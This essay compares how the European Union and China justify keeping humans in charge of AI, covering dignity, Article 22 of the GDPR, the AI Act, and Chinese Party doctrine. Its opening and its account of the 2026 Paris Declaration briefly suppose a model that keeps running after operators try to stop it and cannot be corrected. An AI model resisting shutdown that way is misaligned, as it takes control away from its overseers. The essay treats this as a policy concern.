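# How national ideologies shape official reasoning about keeping humans in charge of AI

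## What do governments mean by keeping humans in charge of AI?

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the principle that people should have the final say over what AI systems do. Almost every government with an AI policy endorses it. The principle covers cases as different as a bank's software turning down a loan, a weapon picking its own target, and a powerful model that keeps running after its operators try to stop it. Governments also give different reasons for the principle and differ on who should have the final say, which may be the citizen who wants the loan, an elected commander, a ruling party, or a sovereign state.

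In 2026 the shared language of human control spread unusually far. Opening a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi asked how people should get along with thinking machines, and answered that AI should be humanity's trusted tool and always remain under human control (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). In the same passage he objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others. Two months later the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and for a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. In November nine AI companies and nine governments, among them Japan, Canada, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, signed the *Paris Declaration on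 AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The signatories named loss of control as a risk to manage, meaning that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. The companies promised mechanisms for shutting down the models they run. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the declaration sets no deadlines or penalties.

Governments that agree on little else all promise to keep humans in charge of AI, but they do not promise the same thing, and some of the promises are not binding. Part of the problem is that three similar terms mean different things. Human primacy is the claim that humans should rank above machines in authority and have the final say on important matters. Human oversight is a duty or power of named people to monitor an AI system, overrule it or stop it. Human control is the wider condition in which people can direct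 a system and prevent it from acting against their decisions. Any government can assert primacy for free, but oversight costs money because somebody has to hire, train and empower the overseers. Control also depends on the technology, since an overseer whose stop button does not work has formal oversight but no control.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, criticize policy writers for conflating oversight with control. They reserve "control" for operational steps that people take before or while a system acts.

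### Approving, supervising and setting the rules

Suppose a bank's software gives a loan applicant a low score and the bank refuses her the loan. Humans could have been in charge of that refusal in three different senses.

One meaning is approval, as when a loan officer must confirm a refusal before the bank sends it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare this officer to a gate and ask whether the refusal could still go out without the officer. If it could not, the officer is usually described as "in the loop".

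Under supervision ("on the loop"), the software refuses applicants by itself, while an officer watches and can reverse a refusal or halt the system. The letters would go out without her, so Baum and Laux compare her to a switch. They point out that an influential scale of automation levels from 2000 treats the move to this arrangement as just one more step. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes in time. Baum and Laux consider this a change in kind, because the human's silence now counts as approval.

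In the third sense, humans set the rules, but nobody looks at the woman's application. A legislature forbids lenders to use certain data, or a regulator sets the conditions under which a bank may automate credit decisions.

Human approval of each decision, human power to stop the system, and state regulation can each exist without the others. In a country with no law on credit scoring, a bank officer may confirm four hundred loan refusals a day with no time to read them and no power to suspend the software. Another bank may let its software refuse applicants on its own but employ someone trained to check samples and stop the model when the pattern looks wrong. A state may regulate in detail what goes into a score while no one at the bank reviews individual applications.

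Requiring a person to approve every case is not clearly the best way to keep humans in charge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval as the strongest but slowest form of human involvement, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. It also reports a finding that dermatologists became less accurate when researchers showed them an AI's wrong answer. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Chen (2019) in which an algorithm's risk scores changed people's decisions and sometimes made them worse or less fair, although a human formally made every decision.

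European law contains both ideas. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and lawyers widely read it as requiring a human in the loop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, which face stricter duties because of where organisations use them. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect the applicant better, since a bank can satisfy the wording of Article 22 with an officer who clicks without thinking. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026), sets a similar standard, under which oversight is deliberate and counts as effective when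 it makes harms rarer and less severe.

That argument is conceptual and does not show that real supervisors do well. Baum and Laux note that a supervisor must stay alert without the engagement that comes from taking part, so supervising may be harder than approving. Still, the incentive problem with approval is real. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", explains that when a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, a firm gains by saying its system has one and explaining nothing further. Courts can narrow such exemptions. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so having a human at the bank does not necessarily exempt the score from Article 22.

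Rule-setting matters more as machines get faster. A car's automatic emergency brake acts too quickly for anyone to approve or veto, but a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count this as supervision in advance, provided the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. They expect it to stay workable for AI agents that act too fast and at too large a scale to watch. A parliament is further removed from the machine and may take years to revise its rules.

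Official texts do not distinguish between these. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, present human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and "human-in-command" as alternative ways to achieve oversight. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, describes human-in-command as high-level supervision of a system. According to *Human Agency and Oversight*, the guidelines define human-in-the-loop as the capability to intervene in every decision. Under Baum and Laux's test, a person who can intervene but does not have to is a switch. Xi's phrase "under human control" is looser still. The means he listed were laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. These are all the work of a state that sets rules, and none gives a loan applicant a particular person to appeal to.

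### Ideologies, documents and degrees of commitment

Ideology here means a settled set of political and philosophical ideas about persons, the state and authority that officials draw on to justify policy. The term is neutral, and covers both the European belief in human dignity and the Chinese Communist Party's view of its own leading role. The ideas have to be older than the AI policy and visible outside it, in constitutions, party doctrine or earlier law, because inferring a government's ideology from its AI rules and then using that ideology to explain the rules would be circular.

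An official document is a text that a government, or a body acting on its authority, issues in its own name. Proposals from companies, academics and think tanks do not count, even when ministers quote them.

These documents differ greatly in authority. A speech shows what a leader wants to be heard saying, and the leader can say something else next year. A strategy goes further, since ministries may plan and spend by it, but a citizen cannot sue a ministry for neglecting it. A directive, in the American sense, is an order from the head of a department. It binds the officials and soldiers below, and a successor can withdraw it with a signature. (An EU directive is a law that member states must carry out.) A statute binds people outside the government, and often the government too, until a legislature changes it.

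The commitment scale ranks these differences. It is a tool for the comparison in the following sections. No government uses it, and it has no legal standing.

| Step | What places a commitment here | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Statement | A government declares an aim and puts no duty on anyone | Paris Declaration, 2026 |
| 2. Non-binding guideline | Officials advise people how to act, and ignoring the advice has no legal consequence | The European Commission's expert guidelines, 2019 |
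| 3. Executive instruction | A superior orders subordinates inside the government | The American military directive on autonomous weapons |
| 4. Binding law | A rule binds firms, citizens or the state itself, and a court or regulator may act on a breach | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act |
| 5. Enforced law | A court or regulator has ruled on real cases under the rule | Article 22 of the GDPR |

The scale applies to individual commitments, so one country can be at step five on credit decisions and step one on weapons. A statute that exempts the army does not commit it to anything.

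The scale measures a policy's force but not its content, so an enforced law that demands a meaningless click ranks above a thoughtful guideline. It probably also understates the weight of speech in a one-party state, where officials treat the leader's words as guidance whether or not a law follows. Other scales measure content instead. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades countries by how much human involvement their policies require, from none, through encouragement without a mandate, to a human in the loop for every critical decision. It has separate grades for whether a policy defines meaningful human control and whether operators can override a system or shut it down. But its top grade for human involvement goes to policies that require a human to approve every critical decision, the arrangement most prone to rubber-stamping, and its grades do not show whether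 anyone has enforced a policy. An adequate description has to cover both which human does what and what happens if nobody does it.

### Bradford's three models and two rival explanations

The best-known account of why governments differ is *Digital Empires* (2023) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. It covers digital regulation as a whole, including AI, and describes three "digital empires", each with its own model. Bradford's essay *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, drawn from the book, explains the ideas behind the models. The American model is market-driven. It protects free speech, a free internet and the incentive to innovate, and treats government intervention as a threat to both efficient markets and individual liberty. The Chinese model is state-driven and aims for technological dominance, social harmony and Communist Party control over what citizens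 communicate. In the European model, which is rights-driven, the state must intervene to uphold fundamental rights, preserve democratic structures and spread the gains of the digital economy fairly. A 2024 ProMarket extract from *Digital Empires* calls these "varieties of digital capitalism" that rest on different theories of how markets, the state and rights relate.

Bradford argues that governments regulate differently because they have "diverging economic theories, political ideologies, and cultural identities", a phrase Huq (2025) quotes in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, a long and critical review of the book. In its strongest form, applied to human control, the claim predicts both the reasons governments give and the duties they accept. The EU would give individuals enforceable rights to have a human involved, against companies and public bodies alike. China would put companies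 firmly under state authority, with few limits on the state itself. The United States would leave oversight mostly to firms and their customers. Bradford did not make these predictions in this form, but they follow fairly directly from the models.

They also have to be fixed in advance. Bradford identifies central tendencies and readily grants exceptions, including American subsidies to technology firms, a strict Chinese privacy statute, and European governments that used spyware on political opponents. Huq objects that any counterexample can be treated as an exception to a central tendency, which makes the tendency hard to test. The objection is fair, so a test should look at particular commitments rather than the general character of a country's policy.

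Two other explanations compete with Bradford's. One is that ideology shapes only the wording, so governments justify human control differently but make much the same commitments, or none. The other is that power and material interest shape the commitments, whatever reasons officials give.

Davutoğlu's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* compares the AI plans that the American and Chinese governments released within days of each other in July 2025. The American plan promotes deregulation and national supremacy, while the Chinese plan promotes cooperation and shared rules, but Davutoğlu finds that control, legitimacy and influence motivate both. Huq thinks that American and European rhetoric hides a good deal of convergence in policy, and that interests matter more than ideas. He argues that the EU can regulate harshly because it has few large technology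 firms of its own to object, which would explain European strictness without reference to human dignity. He accepts, however, that Chinese digital surveillance grew out of a much older habit of political control, and that ideology partly explains it.

Binding commitments at steps three to five would support Bradford's explanation if they differed by political tradition, even when burdensome, and survived changes in a government's economic or military position. Her explanation would be weaker if governments of the same tradition accepted opposite duties, or if governments of opposed traditions accepted the same ones. The wording explanation would be stronger if official justifications differed while the legal duties beneath them matched, or if warm language about humanity regularly went no further than step one. It would be weaker if different reasons led to correspondingly different duties.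 The interest explanation would be stronger if commitments matched a country's arsenal, AI industry or dependence on foreign suppliers, and strongest if a government dropped a commitment when its position changed but its ideology did not. It would be weaker if a government accepted binding limits that significantly reduced its own power, for reasons it had long professed.

Many cases fit both an explanation based on ideas and one based on interests. The EU's laws on automated decisions are as consistent with a tradition of individual rights as with the interests of a continent that buys much of its AI from abroad. Cases where ideas and interests favor different policies are more useful for telling the two explanations apart. France is one, because it belongs to the rights-driven EU and also has nuclear weapons.

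## Why does the European Union base human oversight on dignity and individual rights?

European lawyers who defend human oversight usually begin with the person on the receiving end of a decision. Take the woman whose bank refuses her a loan because of a low score. The argument on her behalf runs like this:

1. She has dignity, a worth that does not depend on how useful or profitable she is.
2. Nobody may therefore treat her as a mere object in a process.
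3. Leaving her case entirely to a machine treats her as such an object.
4. So a machine alone may not judge her.
5. Somebody must be able to step in, hear her and change the result.

The claim that machine judgment turns a person into an object is disputed. Defenders of the claim point out that a scoring model sorts a loan applicant by how people with similar records repaid their loans. Anything peculiar to her case counts only if it is among the inputs, and she cannot argue with the model. Critics answer that a clerk reading from a printed table of income bands does much the same, and that a good model may use more facts about her than a hurried clerk would. The defenders' best reply is that a clerk, or the clerk's manager, can at least be persuaded that the table is wrong for her. That reply supports a right to reach a person who can change the outcome, but it gives much weaker support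 for requiring a person to make the original decision.

### From Kant to a French computer law

The idea of dignity in this argument comes from Immanuel Kant. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished things, which have a price and can be replaced by an equivalent, from persons, who have dignity. He concluded that we must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. Because of the word "merely", a bank may use its borrowers to make money, provided it also treats them as people who can understand and accept its terms.

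Kant's idea entered law after the Second World War. The Italian constitution of 1948 grants citizens equal social dignity, and the first article of West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 makes human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig turned the principle into a test, known as the object formula, under which the state violates dignity when it degrades a person to an object or a replaceable quantity. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied similar reasoning to data in 1969, when it allowed a compulsory household survey but held that the state may not catalogue a citizen's whole personality, because that would treat the citizen as a thing.

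The rule against purely automated judgment came from France, by a different route. In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's files on citizens through a single identifying number. The outcry led to the data law of January 1978. That law barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality, and barred public bodies and private firms from basing one on such a profile alone. It also let people learn and challenge the reasoning behind an automated result that went against them. The law's opening article protects human identity, human rights, private life and liberties, but does not mention dignity, which France's Constitutional Council recognized as a constitutional principle only in 1994.

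So the account that traces the right against automated decisions directly to Kant is partly a reconstruction. The French rule began as a check on an administration that sought too much information. EU legislators extended a version of it to all member states in the Data Protection Directive of 1995, and kept it in Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). By then the EU also had a Charter of Fundamental Rights that opens with dignity, so lawyers could use the German reason to justify the French rule. A current legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, explains Article 22 this way, as protection against becoming the "mere object" of a machine decision. Even so, both the rule and the reason are decades older than any European policy on AI, so officials did not invent them to justify that policy.

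### What Article 22 gives the loan applicant

The right in Article 22 applies only when a solely automated decision has legal effects on a person or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank may let software make such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorizes it and sets safeguards, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

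These exceptions fit Kant rather well, since a person who signs a contract or gives consent takes part in the process as an agent. But they fit badly with the German idea of inviolable dignity, which nobody can sign away. An applicant who has to tick a box to get a mortgage has also consented only in a limited sense. Under either exception, she keeps the right to human intervention, so European law protects that right more firmly than it protects the ban on machine judgment.

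The EU's 2016 companion directive on police data requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that harm a person, unless a law authorizes them and provides at least the right to human intervention. It has no exception for consent or contract.

Article 22 has other weaknesses besides the officer who clicks without thinking. The legislators did not specify what the intervening person must know or be able to do. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that this person should have the authority and competence to change the decision, but only in a guideline. The person also works for the bank. And the right helps one applicant at a time. She can contest her own refusal, but nothing in Article 22 shows her that the software has turned down most applicants from her district. A supervisor who watches the whole system is better placed to notice that, and European policy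 on AI has moved toward this kind of oversight.

### The expert group's definition

In 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The group published a draft for consultation in December 2018 and final guidelines in April 2019. The first of the guidelines' seven requirements for trustworthy AI is human agency and oversight.

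Agency belongs to the person who uses a system or lives with its results, while oversight belongs to whoever runs the system. The group wrote that AI systems "should support human autonomy and decision-making", and it treated the right against solely automated decisions as key to that autonomy. It described three modes of oversight. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision, which the group conceded is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. A human on the loop can also intervene earlier, while engineers design the system. A human in command considers the system's wider economic, social and legal effects and decides whether, when and how to use it.

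The experts also proposed that systems people can oversee less should have more testing and stricter governance. This is sensible engineering advice, but it differs from the dignity argument. Under the guidelines, a member of the bank's board who decided last year to buy the scoring software could exercise oversight as the human in command without ever having heard of the applicant.

### How "human-centric" became a legal aim

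EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators give their reasons. Recitals create no duties by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the law's articles. In recital 6 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the legislators call it a "prerequisite" that AI be a human-centric technology, a tool for people that ultimately serves human well-being. In recital 27, they adopt the expert group's account of human agency and oversight, under which AI serves people, respects their dignity and personal autonomy, and remains open to appropriate human control. Courts can therefore use a guideline at step two of the commitment scale to interpret a law at step four.

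Article 1 of the EU's AI Act lists the promotion of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes. This is only an aim, so companies have no general duty to be human-centric, and a loan applicant cannot sue a bank for falling short of it. Its practical effect depends on how courts interpret the Act's specific duties, such as the human oversight requirement in Article 14.

Dignity has a more direct effect on what the Act forbids. The recitals justify the bans on manipulative and exploitative systems by the values of the Union, listing dignity first. They also describe social scoring as something that may violate the right to dignity. Social scoring means rating people on their behavior or character and then treating them worse in an unrelated part of life. The ban on it covers both governments and companies.

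The rules on live facial recognition by police in public places also require human intervention. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, normally beforehand. In an emergency the police may start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. No one may make a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output. The officials who approve each use are independent of the police, whereas Article 22 does not guarantee a loan applicant a reviewer who is independent of the lender.

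### The single market in the same recitals

The first purpose stated in the European Union's AI Act, in recital 1, is to improve the functioning of the internal market, rather than to protect dignity or individual rights. The Act also guarantees the free movement of AI products across borders. Some member states had begun to explore their own rules, and legislators feared that differing national laws would fragment the market and leave companies unsure which rules applied. Most of the Act therefore rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which grants the power to harmonize market rules. Only some provisions on police use of AI rest on Article 16, which concerns personal data.

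Letting a human overrule the software also serves a commercial purpose. The argument is that people will buy and use more AI if they trust it, and that a supplier known for safe products has an advantage abroad. In the recitals, the legislators hope to make the Union a leader in the uptake of trustworthy AI and a global leader in developing it.

Both aims reappear in the first recital of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

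### Does the language of dignity mask market regulation?

Skeptics think the EU's market aims came before its appeal to dignity and rights. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) traces the AI Act to a product-safety framework of the kind that governs machinery or toys. The European Parliament later added a fundamental-rights agenda, against pressure from the Commission. The paper also reports a widespread view that the Commission wanted to become the world's leading rule-maker on AI.

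Some evidence for the skeptics comes from a member of the expert group, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. He wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that the guidelines were "ethics washing". He and a colleague had drafted red lines, uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. According to Metzinger, members close to industry had the phrase "red lines" removed.

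The Act also puts the market ahead of stronger protection in places. Member states may not add their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorizes them, so a national parliament might be unable to require human review of every automated refusal. National labor law and some other protections can still go further. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, although people targeted by soldiers have the same dignity as people applying for loans. The legislators reasoned that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force. That may be right as a matter of jurisdiction, but the member states have not filled the gap with a common position, and they split when the UN General Assembly voted on human control of nuclear command.

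The EU has only the powers that its treaties give it, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights does not enlarge them. Legislators who want to protect people from software in shops and banks generally have to show that they are improving the market, whatever their motive, so market language at the start of a statute is weak evidence of why they wrote it. The 1995 Data Protection Directive rested on the same market power and still contained the right against automated decisions.

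The content of the rules is better evidence, because a single market needs uniform rules but not strict ones. A wish for free trade in software cannot explain why the EU bans social scoring by governments or gives people a right to human intervention in a tax office's decisions about them. Of the items on Metzinger's list, the Act bans social scoring but does not cover autonomous weapons built only for military use. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament quoted by Chun and colleagues, described the thinking behind the Act this way: "Regulation isn't just rules, it's an opportunity to express our values."

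The skeptics are right about the Act's structure, since the market explains why the rules are European and take the form of product law. But they are wrong to dismiss dignity as rhetoric, because dignity and the older fear of the state keeping files on people explain why the rules include a right to reach a human being.

Protecting people for their dignity and protecting them for economic benefit can still lead to different decisions. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that good regulation is a precondition of competitiveness, because people and firms invest where they can rely on protections. If so, Europe never has to choose between rights and growth. But if trust stopped bringing economic benefits, someone who protects the applicant for those benefits would have to stop, while someone who protects her because she has dignity would not.

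### Sovereignty and the pressure on Article 22

Since 2025 the Commission has put more weight on technological sovereignty, Europe's ability to build, run and change the technology it depends on without permission from foreign companies or governments. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has "tech sovereignty" in her title. The Commission promised very large computing centers, called gigafactories, in its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025. Its *Apply AI Strategy* that October made stronger technological sovereignty an explicit goal and encouraged public bodies to buy European.

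Sovereignty is about who controls the supplier, whereas the dignity argument is about what happens to the applicant. A bank could run an entirely European model in a European data center and still refuse her without anyone reviewing her application, or it could run an American model under a well-trained officer who often reverses its decisions. The two aims support each other in one respect, because an overseer has little real control over a system that a foreign supplier can alter or withdraw. They conflict if officials decide that European firms can catch up only under lighter rules.

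The German research institute GIGA (2025) reported that at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, many states put AI sovereignty and market dominance ahead of human rights, and the EU signaled a move toward deregulation. GIGA still advised the EU to build its own data centers and keep its ethical rules.

The clearest test is Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Commission proposed to amend in November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify digital law. At present, a bank that relies on the contract exception has to show that automation is necessary, which is hard if an employee could have decided just as well. Under the proposal, as Mondaq summarizes it, the bank could use a solely automated decision even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. An applicant could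 still ask for a human afterward, but would lose the presumption that one should have been involved from the start.

Public authorities as well as campaigners resisted the proposal. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked the legislators to keep the prohibition in principle, as the Court of Justice had clarified it, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop the change to Article 22.

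When the member states agreed their negotiating position on the package in October, the Irish minister Thomas Byrne defended it on economic grounds, saying the measures would cut compliance costs and "boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). France and Germany, the two countries with the strongest traditions in this field, did not simply side with individual rights either. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that they opposed a Commission plan to let people refuse online tracking once, in their browser, because they feared it would harm European business.

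Sovereignty has therefore not displaced dignity as the official reason for human oversight. It gives the EU a reason to spend money on its own AI, while the pressure to loosen the rules comes mostly from the older market strand. In November 2026, a coalition including the French human rights league (LDH) urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the member states can start only then. If the final text contains the Commission's version of Article 22, the EU will have weakened an enforced right for economic reasons while professing the same values as before, as the interest explanation predicts.

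## Who is the human in charge in Chinese official documents?

Chinese officials usually justify human control of AI by the good of humanity or of the people as a whole, and the state normally decides what that collective good requires. Individuals, such as someone refused a bank loan, appear in official documents mostly as users with some rights against companies. Protecting them is seldom the reason given for human control.

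### How "under human control" entered the documents

The earliest of the four main texts is the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), or "Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence". A government office for AI planning had set up the committee. Its eight principles do not contain the phrase "human control". The nearest phrase is *anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable", which describes the machines. The committee wrote that they should become more transparent, reliable and controllable so that people can audit, supervise and trace them, but it did not specify which people.

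It also asked developers to respect *renlei quanyi*, literally the rights and interests of humankind. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), from a project now at Stanford University that follows Chinese technology policy, uses "human rights" here, but the ordinary Chinese term for human rights is *renquan*. The difference matters in a comparison with Europe because the loan applicant can claim a right against somebody, while others can look after her interests without asking her.

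Two years later the same committee focused much more on the individual. In *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), China's Ministry of Science and Technology published the committee's "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence". The norms mention *renquan* (human rights), so Chinese documents on AI do not avoid the term altogether. One sentence gives humans full power to make their own decisions, including the right to decline an AI service, to leave an interaction and to stop a system at any time, and requires that AI always remain under human control. The grammatical subject of that sentence is humankind, but only a particular person can leave a conversation with a chatbot, so under a later article suppliers should give users an easy way out of AI mode. Under another article, people who manage AI, including officials who write policy, must protect privacy, freedom and dignity and must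 not harm people through improper use of power.

A European lawyer would recognize much of this, but the norms are not binding, which puts them at step two of the commitment scale. According to the translators' note in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, the committee specified neither a method of enforcement nor any punishment.

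Xi launched the third text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), as a diplomatic proposal in October 2023. It gives the duty to keep AI under human control to "R&D entities", the organizations that develop it. It drops the personal rights to decline, leave and stop, and brings back *renlei quanyi*, this time with an official English translation, "the rights and interests of humanity". The Chinese version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, makes protecting *shehui anquan*, the security of society, a precondition for developing AI. (The official English translation is "social security", which does not refer to pensions here.) The equal rights to develop and use AI that the ministry mentions belong to countries. The initiative is still China's reference text, and China (2025) submitted it again to a United Nations panel in November 2025.

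In the Chinese text of his Shanghai speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, Xi (2026) called AI a *kexin gongju* (trusted tool). A tool has no authority of its own, so this is a claim of human primacy, and the means of control he listed all belong to the state. He also called for measures against *shikong* (loss of control). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in DigiChina's *Forum*, describes this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

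Between 2021 and 2026, the phrase "under human control" stayed the same, but responsibility for that control moved from the user to the developer and then to the state. Some of that shift comes from the type of document, since ethical norms for engineers naturally discuss users and a speech to foreign leaders naturally discusses states. But Xi personally put forward only the two later texts, and they carry more political weight.

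### "People-centered" and "human-centric"

The last three of the four texts contain the phrase *yiren weiben*, which official translators render as "people-centered". It closely resembles the European term "human-centric", which Chinese translators commonly translate with the same phrase. The word *ren* has no singular or plural, so it can mean a person, people or human beings. Literally, the phrase is an instruction to take people as the root.

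The human in charge was originally a ruler. A well-known early description of people as the root of the state appears in the *Guanzi*, an ancient collection of writings on statecraft, which advises that a state is firm when this root is in good order and in danger when it is not. The advice gives people great importance, but it is addressed to the man who governs them.

The modern slogan, *yiren weiben*, dates from 2003, when the Party's Central Committee under Hu Jintao adopted it as a guide to development after years in which local officials had pursued growth at the expense of health, welfare and the environment. The Party wrote it into its constitution in 2007. At home, Xi has more often used *yi renmin wei zhongxin*, "with the people at the center", in which *renmin* is a political term for the people of a state. English translators tend to write "people-centered" for both. In the AI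 documents, officials kept *yiren weiben*, which suits a foreign audience because *ren* is a wider term that includes everyone.

Like the European idea of dignity, this idea is therefore older than AI policy and independent of it, but it leads to a different test of whether a system serves people. A European who calls a bank's credit-scoring software human-centric should be able to explain what a refused applicant can do next. A Chinese official can call the same software people-centered because it widens access to credit, reduces fraud and keeps the banks stable, even if a refused applicant has nobody to complain to.

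The contrast has limits, since the recitals of the EU's AI Act also mention human well-being in general and the 2021 norms mention dignity. The two traditions differ in which consideration takes priority. The 2021 norms put the public interest first, whereas in the German version of the dignity argument, no public benefit can justify treating the applicant as an object.

### Marx, the Party and security

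In Marxist theory, machines are means of production, and whether they help or harm people depends on who owns them and for what purpose. Marx wrote in *Capital* (1867) that a craftsman makes use of a tool, whereas in the factory the machine makes use of the worker. He blamed the owners for this, since the same machine could have shortened the working day. A government that reasons this way can welcome AI while distrusting its owners. Zhang (2026), the Party secretary of Renmin University, uses Marxist vocabulary in *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* to describe generative AI as transforming both the productive forces and the relations of production.

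Two days before Xi's speech, the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Forever Be a Tool of Humans"), a commentary under a pen name that applies Marx directly to human control of AI (Wen, 2026). Wen worries that people will give up their own judgment and submit to the algorithm's output. Wen writes that Marx saw a machine as human ability in material form, which should not become a force that dominates people. In Wen's account, the danger grows when AI distributes information, resources and opportunities in ways that ordinary people can neither understand nor question. Wen proposes better laws, ethics reviews over a system's whole life, accountability for companies, and public education about AI.

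This is a serious account of what people lose when software decides for them, and it fits the loan applicant's case. But it is less Marxist than it looks, because Wen blames "Western instrumental rationalism", a habit of judging everything by efficiency, and doesn't discuss who owns the machines. Academic Marxists in China are blunter about ownership. Yaqi Wang (2026), in *基于马克思的“机器体系”叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系*, recalls that for Marx the machine system raised productivity and was also capital's instrument for exploiting workers. Ownership is probably an awkward subject for a Party journal because private firms build many of China's leading models and the government wants those firms to grow.

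If machines should serve the people, somebody has to decide what serves them. None of the four main texts mentions the Communist Party, but Party doctrine and the constitution give it that role. The Party calls itself the vanguard of the working class, the Chinese people and the Chinese nation, and says it represents the fundamental interests of the overwhelming majority. Since 2018, the first article of the state constitution has called Party leadership the defining feature of Chinese socialism. "The people" has also never simply meant everybody. In a 1949 essay on the people's democratic dictatorship, Mao listed the classes that belonged to the people and argued for denying political rights to those he called reactionaries.

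The full argument is that AI should serve the people, the Party represents the people, and so the state under Party leadership should direct AI. It depends mainly on the claim that the Party represents the people. Critics object that without competitive elections the people cannot confirm or revoke that claim. Party theorists reply that officials consult the public continuously, in what they call whole-process people's democracy, and that rising living standards show the results. A reader who finds this reply unconvincing has no reason to accept that state control is human control in the sense that matters to the applicant.

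Officials pair this claim with the idea that development and security must go together. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it can refer to a reliable model, a protected network or a stable state. Under the "holistic" concept of national security that Xi introduced in 2014, people's security is the purpose and political security, which includes the Party's rule, is the foundation.

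The concept originally covered eleven fields, from military affairs to culture and ecology. Yet in the passage on human control, Xi objects to governments that overstretch national security, a complaint Chinese officials usually direct at American restrictions on chips and other technology. The two positions are compatible if the security being protected is the state's. Each government may then define security at home as broadly as it likes, but may not use it as a reason to hold back another country's development. On that view, a country also loses control of AI when a foreign government can cut off its supply.

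### Confucius, Zhuangzi and the tool

Chinese philosophers often trace human control to a much older tradition, usually citing the phrase *yi dao yu shu*, guiding technique by the Way, where the Way (*dao*) means the right moral order of things. Chen, Wang and Chen (2019), in *Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in China Based on Responsible Innovation*, present this principle as the Chinese tradition of AI ethics and translate it as "technology domination by morality". Qian Wang (2026) proposes combining it with "putting people first", "harmony with nature" and modern scientific culture to prevent the risks of AI.

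The official texts draw little on classical thought. The 2019 principles, the 2021 norms and the 2023 Initiative cite no classical thinkers. The 2019 and 2021 documents call for harmony between humans and machines, but the word may come from "harmonious society", a Party slogan of the 2000s, rather than from the classics. Xi's speech quotes a line from a Han dynasty record of a debate about state monopolies on salt and iron, but the line is about adapting rules to changing circumstances, not the rank of people and machines.

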